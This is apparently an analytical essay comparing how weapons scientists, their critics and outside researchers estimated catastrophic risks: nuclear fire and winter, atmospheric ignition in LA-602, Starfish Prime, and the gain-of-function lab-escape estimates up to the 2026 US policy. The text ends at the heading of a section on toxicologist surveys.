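The Hiroshima bomb caused damage by fire as well as blast, but for decades afterwards American war planners calculated nuclear damage almost entirely from blast. Planners said that fires depended too much on weather and on what was in the buildings for anyone to predict them. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden argues that the Air Force had built its expertise around destroying particular targets with explosives, and so had spent far more effort learning to predict blast than fire.

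In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues developed methods for predicting the fires that large nuclear weapons would cause. The government considered using their work but ended the effort in the early 1990s. Brode had spent much of his career on government-funded weapons research, so this was a disagreement among insiders.

The planners knowingly left fire out of their damage calculations. It stayed out because of a lack of interest, and secrecy made it harder for outsiders to object. Leaving it out made each bomb seem less destructive than it was, which could lead planners to assign more bombs than they needed.

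### Satellites damaged by Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The Earth's magnetic field trapped fast electrons from the explosion, and they damaged at least six satellites, including Ariel 1, Britain's first. Some of the electrons remained for years.

The designers knew about this effect. The Argus tests of 1958 had deliberately created belts of trapped electrons, but with bombs hundreds of times less powerful. The belt from Starfish Prime was stronger and lasted longer than the scientists advising the government had expected. As with Bravo's fallout, small tests were a poor guide to a much larger one.

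Scientists outside the weapons laboratories disagreed beforehand about the danger. Bernard Lovell, a British radio astronomer, publicly opposed the test because of what it might do to the natural radiation belts. James Van Allen, the University of Iowa physicist who had discovered those belts, was reassuring, and President Kennedy cited him when reporters asked about the risk. Lovell was right to worry, though he hadn't predicted the damage to satellites in detail. Van Allen was wrong despite his independence from the laboratories, which suggests that the main problem was missing data.

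### Nuclear winter

Thirty years before the idea of nuclear winter became well known, military scientists studied whether nuclear explosions could cool the planet. In 1952 Lulejian, who later criticised the Bravo forecast, and the astronomer Natarajan Visvanathan examined whether particles thrown up by very large bombs would block enough sunlight to change the climate. They found no appreciable chance of this, in reports that Kunkle and Ristvet call the first description of nuclear winter.

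But the 1952 studies concerned dust from the explosions, while the later theory depended mainly on smoke from burning cities and forests, which absorbs sunlight much more effectively. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out how much smoke a nuclear war could produce. The following year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that land temperatures could fall to between −15°C and −25°C after a large war. Most of these scientists worked at universities, research institutes or NASA, but Turco worked for a defence contractor.

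The outsiders did better here because they identified a pathway that the weapons scientists had left out, the smoke from burning cities. The weapons scientists seem to have missed it because they had little interest in fire, which was also why the war plans left fire out. Secrecy had little to do with it, since anyone could have asked how much smoke a burning city makes.

By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had used a more detailed climate model and found that a nuclear war would cause much less severe cooling than Turco and his colleagues had predicted. Later studies have again found that smoke could cause serious cooling and crop failures, but scientists still disagree about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. These forecasts can't be compared with measured results, as predictions of a bomb's yield can.

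## The calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere

Nuclear weapons scientists also had to predict whether an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire and kill everyone. They correctly concluded that it would not. But they did so in secret, and the best-known figure for the risk, about three in a million, comes from a newspaper supplement published 14 years after the first test.

### How the question arose

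In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists in his office at Berkeley to discuss how to build a bomb. According to *The Los Alamos Primer* (Serber, 1992), the seminar was secret and included Bethe and Teller. One idea was to use the heat of a fission bomb to ignite a large vessel of deuterium. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy when they fuse. If that energy made the surrounding air hot enough to fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world.

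Oppenheimer was alarmed and took a train to see Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. They decided that they needed more experiments to rule out a runaway reaction, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Meanwhile, Bethe did his own calculation and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe said that Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced. In a version retold by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bethe came back after an hour and said "rubbish". Teller later had Emil Konopinski, another physicist on the project, work through the problem in detail.

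Everyone who raised, checked or dismissed the danger was working on the bomb. Outside physicists couldn't check the calculation because they didn't know about the project. Even the insiders had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

In early 1946, the US Navy was preparing to test atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Harvard, wrote to Bethe that an underwater explosion might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Bridgman was wrong about the sea, but the details of the argument he was judging were still classified.

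### What the 1946 report calculated

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, dated August 1946. They compared two rates. Fusion heats the gas, while the gas loses energy mainly because its fast-moving electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the transparent air around it. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The authors therefore calculated a safety factor:

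safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

If this is above 1, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured nitrogen fusion, so the authors deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched, that every reaction would release the maximum available energy, and that all this energy would stay where it was produced. The calculated energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The smallest safety factor was about 1.6, at a little over 100 billion degrees.

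The margin of 1.6 applies only at temperatures that no bomb could produce in the air, though Konopinski and his colleagues still called the shrinking margin "disquieting". Bethe (1946), in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, estimated that the air around a bomb would reach about a million degrees, roughly 100,000 times cooler than the temperature at which that margin applies. Konopinski and his colleagues thought that only a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air to the dangerous temperature. Even then, the hot electrons would lose additional energy by colliding with light, a process called Compton scattering.

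"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" said that some "less simple mode of burning" might still sustain itself. It also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres could cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

By the time they finished the report, the United States had exploded five atomic bombs, including one underwater, so it can't have been the reason anyone approved the Trinity test. Bethe remembered the matter as settled before Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it remains unpublished. The earlier calculations were probably similar, but it is hard to tell how complete they were in July 1945.

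In a private letter to Fermi in October 1945, Teller wrote that a hydrogen bomb did not have "the remotest possibility" of igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risk had been greater at Trinity, the first atomic test, because the scientists' conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. But he had little to gain by inventing doubts about Trinity in a letter to a colleague who had been there.

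### Three in a million, zero and a bet

People still cite Compton's figure of three in a million, including in proposals that AI labs calculate a similar one. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who described a conversation with Compton in The American Weekly in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. In Buck's account, Compton said he would not proceed if the chance of vaporising the earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance turned out to be "slightly less". The figure was therefore the most risk he would accept, rather than the calculated chance. Horgan's article gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

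Buck's article is weak evidence that anyone calculated such a probability. The figure appears in her paraphrase of Compton, and Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. LA-602 calculates a ratio of energy losses to gains and never converts it into a probability. Compton may have chosen three in a million as his limit, and someone may have assured him that the risk was lower, but the only evidence for either is Buck's report of a conversation long after the war.

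Bethe insisted that there had never been any such probability. In 1976 he wrote that ignition was "simply impossible" and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Bethe is the best source on the physics, because he made the first check and understood fusion as well as anyone, but he is a less reliable source on what Compton believed. According to Bethe, Compton never saw Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations and kept worrying. If so, a senior official who had to consider the danger had not read the argument for dismissing it.

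Bethe was more cautious soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. He may not have changed his mind, since scientists often say "extremely unlikely" about things they privately consider impossible. Teller's public account was more certain than the classified report he had signed. In Time's *The Work of Many Men*, he credited Konopinski with proving that the reaction "could not spread under any circumstances". This was very different from the tobacco companies' denials, because the doubts he left out were small.

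At Trinity, Fermi invited colleagues to bet on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if it did, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Bethe said that Fermi didn't believe in the danger and wanted to relieve the tension. Fermi's offer is the least informative testimony, because nobody could collect winnings if the world ended, so the bets can't show what odds anyone believed. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire because the flash was so much bigger and longer than he expected. His fright suggests that the calculations had not entirely removed the idea from his mind, though it wasn't an estimate of the risk.

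### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a physicist before Trinity had calculated that the chance of ignition was one in a billion. By Ord and colleagues' formula, the overall risk would also depend on P(X | not A), the chance of ignition if the safety argument is flawed. The table shows the overall risk if the chance of such a flaw is one in a thousand.

| Chance of ignition if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of ignition |
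|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the first two rows, the physicist's one-in-a-billion estimate hardly affects the answer. For the overall chance of ignition to stay below Compton's reported limit of three in a million, the chance of ignition if the argument is flawed would have to be less than about three in a thousand.

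Ord and colleagues defend one in a thousand as a plausible, even optimistic, chance of a serious flaw. They cite a study estimating that journals would retract between one and ten of every thousand biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics may be more reliable than biomedicine, but many flawed papers never get retracted.

They also say that a sound argument needs an adequate theory, a model that applies the theory adequately to the problem, and correct calculations. If each of these three parts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the whole argument has about a three-in-a-thousand chance. The theory was the strongest part of LA-602. The paper expresses doubts about the model, which might have left out another way for the air to burn, and notes the lack of measurements to put into it.

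The obvious reply is that a flawed safety argument doesn't make the activity it covers dangerous. P(X | not A) may be tiny too, as in the last two rows of the table. One of Ord and colleagues' own examples helps to show this. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would consume the earth. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, based on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the stars we can see.

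Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this kind of argument. People can only observe a universe in which their planet has survived, so the planet's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

There were good reasons to think that P(X | not A) was also tiny for ignition. LA-602 exaggerated the danger at every step, so an ordinary mistake would probably not have reversed its conclusion. Bethe's 1946 article added a comparison with stars. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 times hotter than the air near a bomb, yet the main reactions there take millions of years to use up their fuel. An explosion would need them to run at least 100 trillion times faster. Bethe admitted that the temperatures inside stars were themselves partly theoretical,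 so he treated this as supplementary evidence. The two arguments also relied on the same theory of how nuclei fuse, so one mistake in the theory could have weakened both.

Ord and colleagues argued that no one should simply assume that P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound, is tiny. For the Large Hadron Collider, they wrote that it would be overly bold to put it below 0.15% without a substantive argument. Asking for such an argument is fair, and Bethe and LA-602 had largely provided one by the end of 1946. It is less clear that anyone had done so before Trinity.

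The formula also gives a reason to distrust extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at Oxford, mentioned probabilities below one in 10<sup>40</sup> for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody can be sure enough that an argument is correct to put the overall risk that low. Mangano's published analysis with Steven Giddings was more persuasive because it gave no probability. It offered three arguments in sequence, so that if one failed, the next would still apply.

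### Why a correct answer is weak evidence

The fact that the atmosphere didn't ignite is weak evidence that the scientists checked the danger well. A committee that answered "safe" to every question without calculating anything would also have been right. And if the scientists had wrongly judged the bomb safe, nobody would have survived to record the mistake.

Their other predictions about fusion are more informative. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the group thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, and later found that this was very difficult. They had overestimated how readily fusion starts, which is the safer mistake when judging whether the air will burn. But designers at the same laboratory later underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, which was the opposite kind of mistake. Because the scientists had erred in both directions, their confidence alone was not a good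 reason to believe them.

Better evidence would include a detailed report dated before Trinity, a second calculation by physicists who had not seen the first, and a record of who decided how much risk was acceptable and whether they had read the calculations. Ord and colleagues recommend that a "red" team argue that the danger is real while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively, with each team repeatedly criticising the other's work. They also recommend testing, where possible, whether the same method correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents.

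The Manhattan Project did some of this informally. Teller raised the danger with his colleagues, and Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. The most important check came years after Trinity, in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the results showed that fusion was even less likely than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, Alexander Zucker and the other experimenters were not directly told why anyone wanted the measurements, which probably also made it harder for them to favour the reassuring answer.

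## Rival estimates of the risk of gain-of-function experiments

In 2014 and 2015, scientists on opposite sides of the gain-of-function dispute estimated how often an altered influenza virus would escape from a laboratory and spread. They started from the same American accident reports, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million. Such escapes are too rare to check the estimates against outcomes, but both sides published their calculations, so we can see which steps produced the gap.

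### From the ferret experiments to the funding pause

In 2011 Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams each reported a form of H5N1 avian influenza that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 has killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passes from one person to another. *Dangerous for ferrets* (Doherty and Thomas, 2012) reports that virologists generally regard ferrets as the best animal model for most aspects of human influenza, including its spread. The results therefore suggested that a virus with pandemic potential existed in two laboratories.

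The US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) first wanted the journals to leave out details, then decided in 2012 that both papers could appear in full. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* records that one member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, voted against publishing Fouchier's methods and results in full.

Influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause the work and ended the pause themselves a year later. Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, objected that the decision did not reflect the views of funders, governments or international organisations, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. Interest in the experiments was growing. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) noted in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape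 of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that 22 virologists had proposed similar work on H7N9, another avian influenza.

The critics who met in July 2014 as the Cambridge Working Group included Lipsitch, Inglesby, Osterholm and the molecular biologist Richard Ebright. In a statement quoted in ZNetwork's *An Accident Waiting to Happen*, they said that accident risks with newly created pathogens "raise grave new concerns". Fouchier, Kawaoka and the virologists Vincent Racaniello and Paul Duprex joined Scientists for Science, whose members argued that laboratories could do such research safely and that existing oversight was adequate. The critics came largely from epidemiology and public health and the defenders largely from virology, so the split could reflect either disciplinary habits or a stake in the research.

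In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Officials identified about 18 projects that might fit the description.

### Two estimates from the same accident reports

Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they showed how a risk assessment might work, using reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens and toxins between 2004 and 2010. Workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year is one laboratory-year). That is about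 a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler et al., 2013) had simulated the spread of influenza from one infected worker, and they took from it a 10 to 20% chance that the infection would escape control. Simpler models gave them a wider range of 5 to 60%. Multiplying the wider range by the yearly 0.2% chance of an infection in a laboratory gave a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01 to 0.1% per laboratory-year, or one pandemic per 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years.

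They estimated that a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because their inputs (24% of 7 billion people infected, 1% of whom die) give about 17 million deaths. Their final range, 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, fits the corrected figure better.

Fouchier answered in January 2015. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015), he argued that these averages ignored the precautions in his laboratory at Erasmus MC, a medical centre in Rotterdam. He calculated that an infection there followed by onward spread would happen "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years". Since he adjusted his critics' figure for the chance of a pandemic, the two results are comparable. If we take the upper end of each range, these are the steps that separate them:

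| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ten workers, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | Counted |
| Leaving out bacterial infections | 4 | Counted, with zero viral infections treated as fewer than one |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumed |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | Measured in the general population |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Measured in influenza patients and contacts elsewhere |
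| Less virus shed by vaccinated, treated workers | 100 | Assumed, with reference to other studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Assumed from a drop in contacts from about 100 to one or none |
| Lower transmissibility in people | 2 | Assumed |

The first five steps reduce the chance of an infection from about 1 in 500 per laboratory-year to 1 in a million. The other three reduce the chance of onward spread from 60% to 0.003%. Together, the eight steps divide the risk by about 40 million.

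The four assumed factors make Fouchier's estimate of the risk 200,000 times lower, while the four based on counts or measurements make it only about 200 times lower. Without the assumptions, his result would have been about once in 165,000 years. He acknowledged some of this, writing that nobody knew how much his containment reduced the risk and that he assumed "at least a factor of 10". He also called his estimates conservative, which is hard to defend when so much of the result depends on assumptions.

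### The critics' reply

The journal, mBio, published *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) the same day. It begins with Fouchier's decision to exclude bacteria. None of the reported infections was viral, so this left zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, which he treated as a rate below 1 in 2,044. But zero infections can also be the result of luck. If the true rate is p per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing no infections in n laboratory-years is about e<sup>−pn</sup>, which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Zero infections in n laboratory-years are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with any rate up to about 3/n.

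With 2,044 laboratory-years, 3/n is 0.15%, slightly below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby started with. The 0.15% figure is too low for an upper limit, because the total includes bacterial laboratories and laboratories at other biosafety levels. Lipsitch and Inglesby knew of no evidence that bacteriologists have more accidents than virologists, and pointed out that workers had caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in several other countries.

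Counting by workers is also problematic, because Fouchier's 70,000 worker-years included everyone with permission to enter, however little time they spent inside. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred records from the laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. That is about 1% per full-time worker per year, roughly 170 times the rate from the CDC reports. These records are older, and practices may have improved since, but the difference shows that the estimated risk depends heavily on how a year of work is defined.

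They also accused Fouchier of counting protections twice. Many of the workers in the accident statistics already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2% figure partly reflects infections that occurred despite these protections. Reducing it again for vaccination and drugs assumes that those workers were unprotected. They thought it more realistic that vaccination and treatment would reduce the amount of virus a worker sheds five- to eightfold, rather than a hundredfold, and only if someone noticed the exposure in time.

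Fouchier multiplied his factors as if the safeguards worked independently, and that assumption matters more than any single number in the table. Quarantine and post-exposure antiviral drugs both fail when nobody notices the exposure. If that happens one time in ten, neither measure helps in those cases, however strict the quarantine, and together they reduce the risk about tenfold instead of the 500-fold in his calculation.

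Some accidents also happen outside the laboratory that made the virus. In three incidents at the CDC in 2014, involving H5N1, anthrax and Ebola, staff sent material out of high-containment laboratories believing it was harmless. Sealed cabinets in Rotterdam can't protect someone in another building who doesn't know what is in the tube. Fouchier's model omitted this pathway, which is a good reason to doubt his estimate of 33 billion years even if every safeguard in the table works as well as he claimed. Lipsitch and Inglesby called it a prime candidate for Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed safety arguments.

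The most awkward objection to Fouchier's argument was that it undermined the experiments' claimed benefits. He had argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. But researchers had justified the experiments by saying that they would help health officials recognise dangerous viruses in nature, which works only if results in ferrets predict what happens in people. If we suppose, as Lipsitch and Inglesby did, that a quarter of the altered viruses would be dangerous to humans, the risk falls to a quarter of their estimate. They thought even this lower risk was far too high, and officials relying on the experiments would be wrong about three viruses in four.

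Fouchier had already responded to part of this, saying that scientists could still learn from ferrets how viruses spread through the air, even if the results needed checking before being applied to humans. That supports the experiments as basic science but weakens the case for them as an early warning system.

He had also described the virus differently in 2011, when he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Inglesby suspected that the later, milder description was meant to make the experiments seem less risky. Each description was convenient at the time, since a dangerous virus makes a discovery look important and experiments on a mild one are easier to defend. But both statements were public, so they don't show whether his private belief changed. The milder view also had some evidence behind it, because none of the six ferrets infected through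 the air had died. With so few animals, the true death rate could still have been as high as 46%.

### The case for judging one laboratory at a time

Fouchier was right that a national average doesn't describe a specially built laboratory. His staff used airtight boxes with built-in gloves instead of the open-fronted cabinets found in ordinary level 3 laboratories. The boxes were kept at lower pressure than the room so that any leak would draw air inwards. Staff worked in pairs when handling animals, and alarms kept them out when equipment failed. Their antibody levels after vaccination averaged about 25 times the level that scientists generally accept as protective against seasonal influenza. The CDC inspected the facility every three years.

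His critics accepted part of this. In their first article, Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed better containment, vaccination and antiviral drugs among the reasons their estimate might be too high, and had invited others to modify it. In their reply, they said impartial assessors should decide how much credit to give the extra precautions. But they did not offer a corrected estimate for Fouchier's laboratory, so their figure of 0.01 to 0.1% remained an estimate for a typical American laboratory that handled mostly other pathogens.

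If we accept Fouchier's tenfold reduction for containment and the eightfold reduction in shedding that his critics considered realistic, but nothing else, the risk is roughly between 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 800,000 per laboratory-year. This estimate is generous about detection, and it excludes accidents elsewhere and some protection from vaccines. Even so, someone can take Fouchier's precautions seriously without arriving at a figure anywhere near 33 billion years.

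Fouchier also pointed out that he knew of no laboratory-acquired infections in a decade of transmission studies with influenza viruses, and no recorded releases in over a century of influenza research. The possible exception was the epidemic of 1977, when an H1N1 strain reappeared after two decades. Osterholm was convinced that the strain had leaked from a Russian laboratory working on a vaccine. Fouchier answered that nobody knew what had happened and that containment was poor in those days. His point about containment is fair, but the dispute over 1977 makes the lack of recorded releases less reassuring.

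Fouchier added that natural influenza pandemics occur about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Even his critics' figures support this for a single laboratory. But the risk of a laboratory accident adds to the natural risk, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra risk is acceptable.

### Counting every laboratory

Lynn Klotz, a scientist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, thought that both sides were paying too much attention to one laboratory. In *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (Klotz, 2015), he calculated the chance of at least one escape from n laboratories in y years:

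E = 1 − (1 − P)<sup>yn</sup>

The CDC-based estimate of the chance that an infection escapes from one laboratory in one year is 0.2%. At that rate, 30 laboratories operating for ten years would have a 45% chance of at least one escape. A rate ten times lower gives about 6%, and Fouchier's estimate of one in a million gives 0.03%.

Klotz argued that even this last figure was unacceptably high. He assumed a 10% chance that an escape would cause a pandemic and that the pandemic would kill 140 million people, which gives 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year. He wrote that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with that many potential deaths.

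In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (Fouchier, 2015), Fouchier objected to nearly every input. He said that just over a handful of laboratories did this work, all with rigorous safety practices, and that a death toll of 140 million went far beyond any influenza pandemic on record. By 2017 there were 14 such laboratories, according to a count by Klotz cited in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. Klotz's earlier figure of 30 had therefore been too high, though the number soon grew beyond Fouchier's handful. But the number of laboratories hardly affects the estimate of 14 deaths, because that estimate is for each laboratory.

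Fouchier's stronger objection was that Klotz had accepted his infection rate but not his estimate of the chance of onward spread. Klotz replaced that estimate, about 1 in 100,000, with 1 in 10 and gave no reason. With Fouchier's estimate, the expected deaths fall from 14 per laboratory-year to about one per 700 laboratory-years, so Klotz had not shown that the work was too dangerous on Fouchier's own assumptions. The result depends on whether vaccination, drugs and quarantine would stop an infected worker from infecting others, which nobody had tested with these viruses.

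In the same reply, Fouchier conceded to Lipsitch and Inglesby that his tenfold factor for containment was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some avian viruses, and that biosafety measures couldn't stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He said the laboratory's security was well audited but that he couldn't disclose the details. These concessions are some evidence that he wasn't just being stubborn, but he didn't recalculate his estimate of 33 billion years.

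All of Fouchier's adjustments lowered the estimated risk. We would expect that from motivated belief, but also from an honest description of a laboratory that was safer than average. His choice of such large factors where data were missing is better evidence of motivated belief. He declared that he worked in the field, that the European Union and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded him, and that he held a related patent. His critics also had a position to defend, having campaigned for a moratorium, but their original article listed possible errors in both directions.

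### The Gryphon assessment

NIH commissioned an independent assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. The eight-month study covered accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits, and its leader, Rocco Casagrande, presented the results to the NSABB in January 2016. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) described the assessment as comparative, meaning it estimated how much altering a virus changed the risk of working with it.

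Gryphon had good reason to compare viruses with one another. A worker is equally likely to overfill a tube whichever virus is in it, so the unknown rate of human error cancels out when one virus's risk is divided by another's. But the public dispute was about absolute risk, which Gryphon couldn't estimate without the error rate. According to *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015), the firm's December 2015 draft said that no robust data on this rate existed. The team knew of no laboratory-acquired infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal influenza, but couldn't tell whether none had occurred or whether it lacked the reports.

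Gryphon then assumed in its draft that three infections had gone undetected, and calculated that those 100 laboratories together could trigger a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz thought three was probably too few, since influenza is often mild and a worker who catches it will usually assume it came from someone outside the laboratory. The more basic problem is that Gryphon had no observed infections on which to base any number.

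Klotz also used Gryphon's figures for modified avian influenza. The firm estimated that a laboratory with the precautions used for SARS was about 33 times less likely to have an infection than one working on seasonal influenza, which supports Fouchier's general point about containment. Gryphon put the chance that an infection would start a local outbreak at 2%, and the chance that the outbreak would become a pandemic at 20%. Klotz objected that including the local outbreak as a separate step made the estimated risk 50 times too low. But a pandemic has to begin with a local outbreak, so including that step makes the estimate too low only if the 2% figure is too low.

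The table shows how these calculations compare for a single laboratory working on modified avian influenza.

| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year |
|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, with the rough correction for Fouchier's precautions | 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 800,000 |
| Klotz, using Gryphon's draft figures | 1 in 5.6 million |
| Klotz, using Fouchier's infection rate and 10% onward spread | 1 in 10 million |
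| Fouchier | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

Klotz based both figures on other people's numbers, which he accepted for the sake of argument, so neither is his own best estimate. He also warned that long intervals between expected pandemics can make an activity look safer than it is. If one laboratory's work has a 1 in 5.6 million chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 90 million people, that is still about 16 expected deaths per year.

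*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* took Gryphon's report to imply that all gain-of-function research in the United States together carries a 0.002 to 0.1% chance per year of causing an accidental pandemic, and that deliberate misuse is about as serious a risk. The range is fiftyfold, although the report was supposed to settle the argument.

### US policy up to 2026

The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky proposals case by case. After Covid-19, the argument over the virus's origin, including the "Proximal origin" messages, made the subject much more political. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order restricting the research. Ebright called it a "major step", while other critics were disappointed that it didn't ban federal funding immediately (Reason, 2025). That July, NIH said it was suspending funding for 40 projects.

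The funding ban announced on 28 July 2026 is set out in the United States Government (2026) *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaces rules based largely on lists of pathogens with a definition based on the outcomes of research. Research counts as "dangerous gain-of-function" if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or changing which species it infects. Research that only might produce such an outcome is "potential" dangerous research, which agencies may fund if an independent board finds that it falls outside the ban. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects already suspended would stay suspended until the new procedures were in place.

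The policy sets no threshold for how probable an escape or a pandemic must be before research counts as dangerous, so it doesn't endorse either Fouchier's estimates or his critics'. Lead researchers must first judge whether their own proposals meet either definition. The board, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, may then audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declare harmless. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The penalty gives researchers a reason to report doubtful cases, but declaring the work harmless still avoids a long review.

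The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected in a statement that the definitions were broad and the line between dangerous and "potential" research ambiguous. It said that some work done under earlier government guidance now seemed to count as dangerous, and that the ban would leave the country less prepared for infectious diseases. Other infectious disease and biosafety experts shared the worry about preparedness in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The society represents many scientists whose funding the policy affects, but its complaint about ambiguity doesn't depend on any estimate of the risk.

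Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and took it to cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He is a virologist, so training in virology doesn't determine every scientist's view, though a poll of virologists and epidemiologists is better evidence of how training affects views than one man's opinion.

The government may also start collecting better accident data. In August, NIH (2026) published a draft policy that would require institutions it supports to report confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infections and every incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4. The draft covers naturally occurring human pathogens as well as genetically modified ones. Such reports could show whether infections are as rare as Fouchier believed. To calculate an infection rate, however, researchers would also need to know how many laboratories were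 working at each level and for how long, which Lipsitch and Inglesby could not find out in 2014.

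## Surveys comparing scientists by employer and field

Company archives and published calculations record the views of a few dozen scientists, many of whom were trying to persuade a manager or a rival. With a survey, researchers can ask hundreds of scientists the same question and compare their answers by employer. In several surveys of toxicologists, those who worked in industry were less likely than academics to believe that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will also cause it in people. The gap was 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. Other surveys found differences at least as large between scientific fields.

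### Toxicologists in three countries

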